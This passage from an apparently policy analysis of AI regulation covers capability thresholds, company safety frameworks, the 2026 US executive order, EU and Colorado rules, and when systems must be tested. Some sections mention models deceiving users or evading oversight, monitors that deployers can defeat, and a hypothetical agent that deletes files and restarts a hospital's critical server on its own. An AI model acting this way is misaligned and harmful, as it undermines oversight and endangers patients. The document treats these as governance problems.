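General ability is only a proxy for the abilities that worry regulators. A third study therefore proposes what the Joint Research Centre calls a dual-trigger framework. Models would first take cheaper tests of general capability. Those that passed a set threshold, or that their developers intended for high-risk uses, would then take expensive tests for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of human control. The capability score would be the first filter, as training compute is in Heim and Koessler's proposal, and it would catch Wren. It would cost more than counting operations, because someone has to test every model that might qualify.

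### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies mostly define capability thresholds by specific dangers rather than general ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies that 12 companies had published by December 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of them.

The policies typically start from a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could cause a catastrophe with the company's AI. The company then identifies the ability that would make this possible, tests for it during development and before release, and commits to specific safeguards if the model has it. Most policies also include conditions for stopping a release or further development if the safeguards aren't ready.

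OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model is High if its capabilities significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model is Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. The Critical level includes models that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

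These thresholds are absolute, unlike the European definition. A model that can teach a novice to make a known pathogen counts as High at OpenAI, however it ranks against other models. But companies choose different baselines for judging how much a model helps. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Meta's test, as METR quotes it, is whether an AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If rival models already offer the same help, a new model could cross OpenAI's threshold and arguably stay below Meta's. Meta's baseline makes sense for judging how much one release adds to the danger, but it makes staying below the threshold easier as dangerous models spread.

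California's SB 53 makes these policies legally binding. A large frontier developer must comply with the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. Because the law lets developers set the thresholds, what a company must do after a model shows a dangerous ability depends largely on its own framework.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to add a higher one.

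### The 2026 cases

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company launched that it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, a label it applied as a precaution. Under the company's framework, the label meant that safeguards had to be ready before release, but it didn't stop the release.

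On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. A compute threshold would not have prompted this, because the amount of training had not changed, only OpenAI's estimate of what the model could do.

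On September 1, OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach Critical, the highest level in its framework, in cybersecurity. It began releasing the model to selected organizations two days later. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The framework lets OpenAI release a Critical model with safeguards it considers sufficient, so the classification mainly determined who could use which version.

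Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for help with novel ones. A result like this shows why companies use several levels. With a single threshold, Anthropic would have had to treat a model that can help someone reproduce a known weapon the same as one that can help design a new weapon, or treat both as harmless.

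In both cases, OpenAI applied a label before it was certain, even though the label brought extra work. This is some evidence that companies don't always interpret their thresholds in their own favor, but it is weak because a Critical rating also advertises a very powerful product, and outsiders can't see when a company decided that a model fell just short.

### Companies can rewrite their own rules

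A company that writes its own threshold can also change it, or change what happens when a model crosses it. In December 2025, METR listed Anthropic among eight companies whose policies included conditions for halting development. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as the newsletter Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*.

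The argument for the change is reasonable. If one careful company stops and its less careful rivals continue, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence. But the pledge was supposed to matter most when the company had strong reasons not to stop. It gives little protection if it lapses when competitors are close, and the leading developers have been in a close race for years.

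The definitions also changed. Anthropic's earlier upper threshold for weapons, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to moderately resourced state programs, and METR's quotation of it lists novel weapons design as one example among several. The newer threshold, CB-2, focuses on novel weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still judged that the model had not reached CB-2. That judgment would have been harder to defend under the older wording.

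SB 53 probably permits all of this. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can act against a company that breaks its published rules, but cannot stop it from adopting weaker ones. Because the frameworks are public, journalists and lawmakers can compare versions, as they did with Anthropic's.

Companies know more about their models than legislators do, and Microsoft's policy defends broad, qualitative thresholds on the ground that understanding of these risks is still "nascent and evolving". A legislature that had fixed a detailed definition of dangerous biological help in 2023 would probably have got it wrong. Legislatures could still set minimum requirements, such as a capability level at which every large developer must restrict access, and let companies add to them. They could also require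 companies to get a regulator's consent before loosening a threshold, as some regulators in other industries do with safety plans.

### The federal executive order

The federal government has taken over the choice of threshold for one kind of danger. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells a group of agencies to develop a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination in consultation with other officials.

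On paper, the test is capability. The order mentions neither training compute nor revenue, so a small model that was very good at breaking into computers could qualify. A model with alarming knowledge of pathogens but little hacking skill would not, because Section 3 covers only cyber capabilities.

Participation is voluntary, so Wren's developer could avoid the process by not asking the government whether its model meets the threshold. If a developer does ask and the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. Section 3 also states that it authorizes no mandatory license or permit for new models.

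Outsiders can't check how the test works in practice. The administration finished the framework in early August but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). By mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and it was unclear which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

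Capability may not be the only criterion. People familiar with the plans told Politico that the vetting would focus on the top products of American developers and exempt lower-cost AI software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. An exemption based on price would cover a cheap distilled model like Wren, no matter how well it could hack. The focus on American developers would also leave out foreign models, whose developers have little reason to volunteer.

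There are also doubts about how voluntary the process is. In June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from the public. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies will not feel free to refuse after seeing a rival lose its products. That seems right, though the think tank is a regular critic of the administration. The government exerted this pressure through export law, without announcing any capability threshold.

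The government can publish the criteria for a capability test while keeping the questions secret. Publishing the questions of a hacking test would help attackers and let developers train their models to do well or badly on it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules for encryption have long used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government's own methods stayed classified. She proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether they face a review, followed by classified tests.

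Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The same official oversees the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outside expert can catch mistakes. The paper proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already handle classified work and take no money from AI developers, so they would have no stake in the result.

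### A public federal definition

Maldonado proposed a more open version in August 2026. Congress would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to define frontier models by capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The center would consult companies and update the definition regularly. (By October the government had renamed this center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) Other laws, which apply to how people use a system, would still cover discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data.

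Like other critics of compute thresholds, she worries that they will cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. She also fears that state and federal definitions will diverge as each legislature revises its own. A single technical body could respond to developments like distillation faster than three state legislatures and Congress.

Maldonado does not specify who would test the models or which models they would test. Testing every model would bring back the expense that compute thresholds were meant to avoid, so the center would need a cheap first screen. Training compute and a general capability score are the obvious candidates. The center would also have to decide how strong a test result should be for a court to accept it, since some capability tests are more reliable than others.

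A deeper problem is that the proposal's two aims can conflict. Maldonado wants the definition to track the capabilities that create catastrophic risk and to cover only relatively few models. Suppose that in 2026 only three companies have models that can carry out a serious cyberattack. A definition could then meet both aims. But if distillation and better training methods give 40 companies the same ability by 2029, a definition based on danger must cover all 40, while one limited to the most advanced models will exempt most of them.

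## What duties can be attached to a deployed system?

A capability test measures what a model can do, but not where someone will install it. Suppose a software company uses a model as a coding assistant, and a hospital uses the same model as an agent that maintains its computer network. Each asks the model to free up space on a full server, and each time it writes a command that deletes old files and restarts the machine. The company's programmer reads the command, runs it on a test copy of the server, sees the copy crash and corrects the mistake. The hospital's agent has an administrator's password and runs the command itself on the server that holds the drug records for intensive care.

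A test of the model alone would score both uses the same, because the output is the same. The danger at the hospital comes from the agent having a password and no one checking what it does. A legislature could address both with system-level duties that require hospitals to limit what an agent's account can change and to have a technician approve any restart. Imposing the same rules on the coding helper would mostly waste the programmer's time.

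### Harm depends on context

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, gives the general argument. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never received, so a developer could reliably stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

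Disinformation works the same way. Even if a model refused to write anything false, a propagandist could have it summarize true news stories, then add the misleading context separately. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false material did.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious links stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A company that hosts a model can also watch for suspicious accounts. This is easier than judging one request at a time, because an account may have sent hundreds of requests and investigators may have the resulting attack as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

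They limit their claim mainly to misuse, and they allow exceptions. For example, a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material because it is harmful in any context. They think the argument also applies to accidents, though less strongly. The hospital example suggests that it applies to accidents more strongly than they claim, since the command was normal and only the setting made it dangerous.

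A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of these points but objects to the blanket statement. It argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, so each has to be put in the right place. This seems the better position, particularly for weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor played down the danger of AI help with pathogens, partly because the information was already on the internet. Two years later, Anthropic judged that one of its models, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. When a developer lets anyone download a model's weights, there may be no host to monitor misuse, so the only reliable time to act is before release.

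Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, want developers to disclose where their training data came from and how old it is, so that an industry body or a federal center could rate models for particular uses. They give the example of a model trained mostly on English-language medical literature from North American hospitals, which may fail on records from rural clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Ratings would help a clinic choose a diagnostic tool, but they would not help much with the network agent, which is dangerous because of its password rather than its training data.

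### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU AI Act has the most detailed duties of this kind. Its rules for "high-risk" AI systems do not depend on training compute. Frazier and Reddie describe the Act as treating compute as a proxy for risk, but that is true only of its separate rules for general-purpose models.

A system can be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes ranking job applicants, scoring credit, grading students and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or an elevator, that already needs a safety check by an outside body under EU law. A system with a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people.

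Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider of a system that sorts emergency patients, for example, must identify and reduce the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It might find that the system underrates heart attacks in women because its training records have the same bias. The provider must also test the system against measures chosen in advance and keep managing the risks for as long as the system is in use.

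The system must also log events automatically, so that an investigator can find out why it placed one patient behind another. The provider and the hospital must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The provider and the hospital also share responsibility for human oversight. The provider must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, and the hospital must assign trained people to do this. The Act mentions *automation bias*, the tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests. But a nurse with 40 people in the waiting room may never overrule the system, even if the provider has made it easy to do so.

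Before selling the system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets the requirements. The provider does this itself for most of the listed purposes, while an outside body does it for products such as many medical devices. Self-assessment is cheaper, but a regulator may not look closely at a system until something has gone wrong.

After the sale, the provider must still collect and analyze data on how the system performs, following a written plan, and must generally report serious incidents within 15 days. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

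Probably none of this would apply to the hospital's network agent. Maintaining servers isn't a medical purpose. The list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but a hospital's internal network doesn't clearly qualify. The Commission can add new uses, but only within the areas already listed. Rules based on intended purpose cover the uses legislators thought of, and general-purpose agents are hard to fit into them.

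### Why the EU postponed the duties

These duties do not apply yet. The duties for listed purposes were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and the European standards bodies were supposed to turn such words into concrete steps. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. Several member states were also late in choosing the authorities to enforce the rules. The Commission argued that starting without the standards or the authorities would raise costs and confuse companies, and presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify EU rules for business.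 Civil-society groups objected that people would go longer without protection against faulty or discriminatory systems.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start once it had confirmed that the standards and guidance were available, and no later than the two dates. The final version has fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will apply from those dates even if the standards are not ready.

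The missing standards were a real problem that system-level duties will often face. An error rate that is acceptable for grading essays is too high for sorting emergency patients, so standards writers have to consider many different uses. A compute threshold needs only a number and a way of counting compute. The EU's rules for general-purpose models, which rely on such a threshold, began to apply on schedule in August 2025.

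### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI systems, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An employer that used a high-risk system to screen applicants would be legally presumed to have used reasonable care if it had, among other things, a risk management program, an impact assessment, a yearly review and a way for rejected applicants to appeal.

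The law never took effect. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 30, 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, and then replaced it before that date. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026.

Cost was the main complaint. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between consumer protection advocates and groups worried about the burden on companies with employees or customers in the state. Many people in the technology industry warned that companies would avoid Colorado. The National Law Review reported that Polis had called for revisions in 2024. Even Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, called the first "pretty aggressive", according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

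The effort to revise Colorado's 2024 AI law began long before a lawsuit added pressure near the end. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general on April 9, and that the Justice Department moved to join the case two weeks later, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause.

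The 2024 law never applied to anyone, so the opponents' forecasts that persuaded the legislature were never tested. Nobody knows what the law would have cost or how much discrimination it would have prevented.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to things such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance or education. Technology does this if its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a system. If it rejects someone, it must explain the system's role within 30 days. On request, it must tell the applicant how to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a trained person who can change the decision and does not simply default to the system's output. It must keep records for at least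 three years.

| Duty | EU high-risk rules (from December 2027) | Colorado's 2024 law (never took effect) | Colorado's 2026 law (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | Provider, for as long as the system is in use | Deployer's risk management program | None |
| Assessment | Conformity assessment before sale | Deployer's impact assessment | None |
| Human role | Someone able to overrule or stop the system | Appeal to a person, if technically feasible | Review by a person on request, if commercially reasonable |
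| Checks during use | Provider's continuous monitoring | Deployer's yearly review | None |
| Reports to authorities | Serious incidents | Discrimination, within 90 days of discovery | None |

Colorado removed the duties that would have required a company to look for problems across all its decisions. The remaining duties mostly help individuals after a bad result. If a hiring system ranks women slightly lower, each rejected woman may receive an accurate explanation, and none of them may learn of the pattern. State discrimination law still applies, and the new law confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under it, but a plaintiff has to find the evidence. But a person who lost a job because of a wrong date in a database probably gains more from the 2026 law than from an impact assessment kept at the company. Jones Walker suggests that some of the new duties may be harder to carry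 out than the old ones, since they apply to individual decisions.

Health care is largely exempt. A Colorado hospital covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, could use AI to decide which patients see a specialist first, and would only have to give them a general notice that it uses advanced technologies. If the hospital used AI to hire a nurse, the full set of duties would apply. The law does not cover the network agent, because restarting a server is not a decision about a person.

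Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. In the xAI case, the attorney general also agreed not to enforce the 2024 law or its replacement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI doesn't have to file that request until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and the state had not adopted them by late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the state had published no figures on what the rules would cost, and asked for a year to comply after they become final.

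### Do the tools exist?

A duty to monitor or restrict a system works only if companies can carry it out and someone can check that they did. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 study by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, examines 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the time of use, in the categories of monitoring, verification and enforcement. Monitoring might mean tracking what customers ask for, verification might mean confirming that a company runs the model it claims to, and enforcement might mean cutting off an account.

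Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale, using academic papers and documents from four commercial vendors. The top rating means that a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. The second means that the technology exists but needs roughly two to three more years of work. The third means that the mechanism needs five to ten years of research, and the lowest means that it exists only as an academic idea. Where the sources disagreed, Ansari took the more pessimistic view.

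Fifteen of the 20 received the top rating, but the rating covers only the technology, not its fitness for legal use. For example, a cloud company that logs requests for billing has most of the technology for a logging duty, but it may have no way to prove to a regulator that the logs are complete.

Because the ratings depend on judgment, a second person rated seven of the mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two, both verification mechanisms whose technology the second rater considered further from ready. Ansari reports a *weighted kappa* of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The weighted version gives near misses most of the credit, and the figure falls to 0.53 if every disagreement counts in full. With only seven items, one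 more disagreement would have changed either number a lot, and Ansari advises against relying on the exact figure. The check gives some reassurance that the ratings aren't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that 15 is the right count.

Ansari then considered whether developers, deployers, ordinary users, and people who retrain a model or build scaffolding around it could defeat each mechanism, at three levels of skill and resources. The favorable ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the users have low or medium ability. No mechanism was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. A government that runs a model in its own data center controls the logs and can lie about which model is running. Retraining can also remove controls inside a model, such as refusals of certain requests, although controls on the platform around it may survive.

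These limits matter little for the hospital, which has every reason to want its agent under control, but a great deal for a hostile intelligence service or for a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home, a case that Ansari's ratings do not cover. The available tools are therefore better suited to duties on ordinary businesses than to preventing deliberate catastrophe. Monitoring every request also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking the records of a training run.

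### How many companies would a use-based rule cover?

The economist Samuel Hammond argued in 2024 that regulating AI by use or risk often produces "a far broader regulatory scope", citing the EU AI Act as an example, though many people assume that rules on use burden business less than rules on the technology. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, an article in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, highlighted his point as deserving more attention. Hammond is skeptical of much AI regulation but supports oversight of the leading laboratories, and he considers a compute threshold a light and well-targeted way to identify them for now.

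Colorado's new law covers organizations of any size, including nonprofits, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. A landlord with six apartments who rejects a tenant because of a score from a screening service must explain the score's role within 30 days and keep records for three years. California's SB 53 imposes no duties on a landlord like this, or on almost any other business in California.

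A wide scope can still be justified. Landlords and employers make the decisions to turn people away, so a rule against unfair rejections has to apply to them. The total burden also depends on how much each company must do. If 20,000 businesses each spend five hours a year on notices, that is 100,000 hours, the same as ten laboratories spending 10,000 hours each on safety frameworks. But unlike landlords, the laboratories already employ people for this work.

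Legislatures can also narrow a rule on how AI is used. California's regulations on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's law, exempt smaller businesses. Zweifel-Keegan puts the revenue threshold at about $28 million a year, but a business below it is still covered if it handles the personal information of 100,000 people or households, or earns most of its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The regulations also apply only where a system makes a significant decision without real human involvement. An employer can avoid them by having someone who understands the output review each case and make the final decision, which is roughly what the regulators want. Other states have regulated single uses, such as companion chatbots or digital replicas of performers, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course*.

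Hammond's objection is therefore strongest against laws that are both broad and demanding, and the record so far supports him there. The EU postponed such a law and Colorado repealed one, while three states passed rules on frontier models. But California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which covered very few companies and demanded a lot of them, so a narrow scope doesn't protect a demanding bill.

### Separate laws for separate harms

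Maldonado would leave everyday harms out of her proposed federal definition of frontier models. She thinks discrimination and misuse of data belong in state measures such as Colorado's law, California's rules on automated decisions and Illinois's amendments to its Human Rights Act. The two kinds of law could refer to each other, but merging them would turn the frontier category into "a catch-all".

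The case for separate laws is strong when the harms are clearly different. Testing whether a model can help someone make nerve agents doesn't help an employer judge whether a hiring tool treats women fairly. Many companies need the hiring test, and few of them could run the nerve agent test. Separate laws also let a legislature repeal or delay one without changing the other.

Even a law limited to catastrophic risk needs some duties on the deployed system, because some of the controls against catastrophe are in that system. OpenAI, for example, limits who can use GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities, and a frontier law that covered only the trained network would miss those limits.

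Having two separate sets of laws can also leave a gap. If the hospital's agent wiped the drug records and five patients died, the harm would be far below the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Colorado's law would not apply either, and the EU's list probably wouldn't include the agent. The victims' families could sue for negligence, but no AI law would have required the hospital to restrict the agent's password beforehand. Legislators could close this gap by classifying control of safety-critical computers as a high-risk use, whatever model the agent runs on.

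## When must a system be tested, and when tested again?

A law on testing has to specify when a system must be tested and when an old result stops counting. Suppose the hospital installs its network agent in January with permission only to read server logs, then gives it the administrator's password in June. The model hasn't changed, but a test result from January would be out of date, because the agent could hardly harm anyone then.

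Legislators can require testing at any of five points. During training, a developer can test *checkpoints*, copies of the model that it saves as the run proceeds. It can test before its own staff start using the model, which is the last chance to stop an agent from causing trouble on the company's network. It can also test before release, which is the last chance to keep dangerous weights from the public. After that, it can test again whenever it changes the model or its tools, or at intervals even if nothing seems to have changed.

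### What the laws require at each point

None of the three state laws prescribes a particular test. The legislatures set the reporting dates, and each company decides in its own framework what testing supports the reports.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The statute defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, as Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, so a company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report on it. The company's framework must still explain how it assesses the catastrophic risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The company must also review its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally. These duties are in addition to the confidential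 summaries it regularly sends the state.

New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions, which apply from January. Kwon and Casper, writing before the March amendment, say the act also requires large frontier developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. According to the National Law Review, Illinois will require the same kind of report on new and substantially modified models from January 1, 2028, when the independent audits also begin.

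The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to covering a model's whole life. Its signatories agree to assess systemic risks from the development phase onward, and to evaluate again after certain changes in training compute, inference, or the model's *affordances* (the tools and permissions it can use).

| Point in the system's life | Rule | What the company must do | What the check examines |
|---|---|---|---|
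| During training | EU Code of Practice | Assess systemic risks throughout development | The model |
| Before internal use | California; New York from 2027 | Review its risk assessments before "extensive" use | The model and the company's safeguards, by the company's own methods |
| Before release | California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028 | Publish a report, with risk summaries from large developers | The model, by the company's own methods |
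| Before release | EU Code of Practice | Send the regulator a detailed Model Report | The model |
| Before release | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Complete a conformity assessment | The system |
| After a change | The three states, on the same dates | Publish a new report if the version is "substantially modified" | Whatever the company's framework specifies |
| After a change | EU Code of Practice | Update the Model Report if capabilities change materially | The model with its new tools |
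| During use | California; New York from 2027 | Send regular summaries of risks from internal use | The company's own assessments, with no new test |
| During use | Illinois from 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year | The company's adherence to its own framework |
| During use | EU high-risk rules, from December 2027 | Monitor performance and report serious incidents | The system |

Few of these duties require anyone to test a complete system, apart from the EU's high-risk rules, which depend on a system's purpose. The state laws let a company decide whether to test its model with tools attached. A careful company will run such tests, and its framework may commit it to them.

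### What an Illinois auditor will check

A company might promise in its framework to give every new model 60 hacking tasks before release and to restrict access if the model completes more than 20. If a new model completed 17 and the company released it without restrictions, an auditor under SB 315 would check that the company ran all 60 tasks, counted correctly and applied its own rule. The auditor would not have to decide whether the model was safe to release, or whether the tasks were hard enough to reveal much.

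The Illinois auditor will compare a company's conduct with a standard the company wrote itself, whereas a financial auditor uses accounting standards that other people wrote. The audit is still useful because a company under pressure to release a model may skip a step it has promised to take, and outsiders rarely find out. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full report, and the public will see a redacted summary. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the audits are annual, so a developer that releases a model every two months will release six between audits.

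California twice came close to requiring audits. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from January 2026 and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

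### New tools after release

In March, a large frontier developer releases Alder, a hypothetical model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, as a chat assistant with no tools. The developer reports that its tests show Alder can describe ways to break into a network but cannot try them. In September, without retraining Alder, the developer lets it run programs, use the internet and work unattended for a day.

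California's SB 53 requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides when it has "substantially modified" a model enough to require disclosures, so whether it must publish a new report depends on its own definition. A developer whose framework mentions only retraining can add new tools without a new report. If the framework mentions new tools, the developer must publish a report before launching them, and the attorney general can penalize it for failing to. Two companies can thus make the same change to the same kind of model, and the one with the stricter framework has to do more work. New York's law will work the same way.

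The Illinois audit would not change the answer. An auditor could object if the developer skipped a new test that the framework required, but if the framework doesn't cover tools, the developer has complied. Illinois's ban on material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk, which starts in January 2027, might help a little. A company takes a legal risk if it still describes its product as unable to carry out an attack months after giving it the means.

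The EU Code is clearer for companies that have signed it. Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change, such as "access to additional tools", has materially undermined its earlier case for the model's safety. Alder's developer could hardly deny that adding tools did this, because its earlier case relied on Alder having none. Denying it would be easier if the developer had added file access in April, a browser in June and overnight running in September, and had called each step minor.

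The federal FRONTIER Act, a bill that has not become law, would require a new risk assessment when new features make one necessary. That test fits Alder well, although someone must first decide that an assessment is necessary. The voluntary process under President Trump's executive order would not lead to Alder being tested again, because it gives the government access before release.

If a security firm had connected Alder to the same tools itself, through the developer's paid service, none of the state laws would require a new report from anyone, because the firm has never trained a frontier model and the developer has changed nothing. Even the EU Code puts its duty on the developer, which may not know what tools its customers have connected.

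Requiring a new test for every new tool would be impractical, because businesses connect models to new software all the time and most of it, such as a calendar, is harmless. A legislature could instead require developers to test before release with the most powerful tools a customer could plausibly attach. The March test would then have covered Alder as it was in September, and a new test would be required only when someone added tools beyond those in the original test.

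### Use inside the company

Alder's developer would probably have let its own engineers use the new tools before customers got them. Kwon and Casper studied what regulators could learn about such internal use under the EU rules, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025.

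Internal versions can be riskier than public ones. Companies often remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, because their own researchers find the unrestricted version more useful. They may also let an internal model read private code, start training runs or direct other models, which they would not allow a customer's chatbot to do. When a public product misbehaves, users complain and outside researchers investigate, but an internal system can misbehave without anyone outside the company knowing.

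The paper finds that the scope of the rules is unclear. California and New York both refer to "extensive" internal use without defining it, so a company could measure it by hours of use, the number of staff or how much they rely on the results. The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying non-compliant systems could never apply to a system the developer keeps in its own custody.

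The European position is less clear. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a developer places a model on the market, which under Recital 97 includes building the model into a system and putting that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models that companies use internally for real work. If they are right, developers should have to submit the detailed Model Report for those models too, though nobody has tested this. Yet Kwon and Casper also write that regulators would mainly see the company's general framework.

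They also find that the required assessments are too infrequent for systems that change constantly. A company might assess a system in January, then retrain it daily on its own code and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the system could be much more capable, even if no single change was large enough to meet the company's own definition of a modification. The next summary might mention this, but the law requires summaries of assessments, not the test data behind them.

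Regulators still don't know what to ask for. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights, but officials must first know that a company has something worth examining. New York's registration duty identifies the companies but not the systems they run. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site, and with medicine, where drug companies submit trial plans to the government before starting the trials.

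Kwon and Casper set out several remedies without choosing among them. One is to base duties on what a system does, whatever the company calls the activity. An assessment would be due once a company relied on the system for important work, gave it access to sensitive infrastructure or ran it with reduced safeguards. One could also be due if tests showed, for example, that the model deceived its users, if the model was introduced into a new high-stakes task, or after a series of worrying incidents. Under this rule, Alder's developer would have owed an assessment as soon as its engineers gave the model access to the company's servers.

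These triggers cover the right things, but the company would have to notice and report them. A legislature could instead limit the total inference a system may use before it must be assessed. That limit would be easier to verify, although it would also require an assessment of a harmless system that summarizes a million documents.

The Hugging Face breach, six months after the paper, supports its main claim about unreleased models. It also complicates the remedy, because the breach began in an internal test. A rule that only required more testing before internal use would have required more of the activity that went wrong, so any such rule must also specify how testers contain the model.

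### California's second attempt

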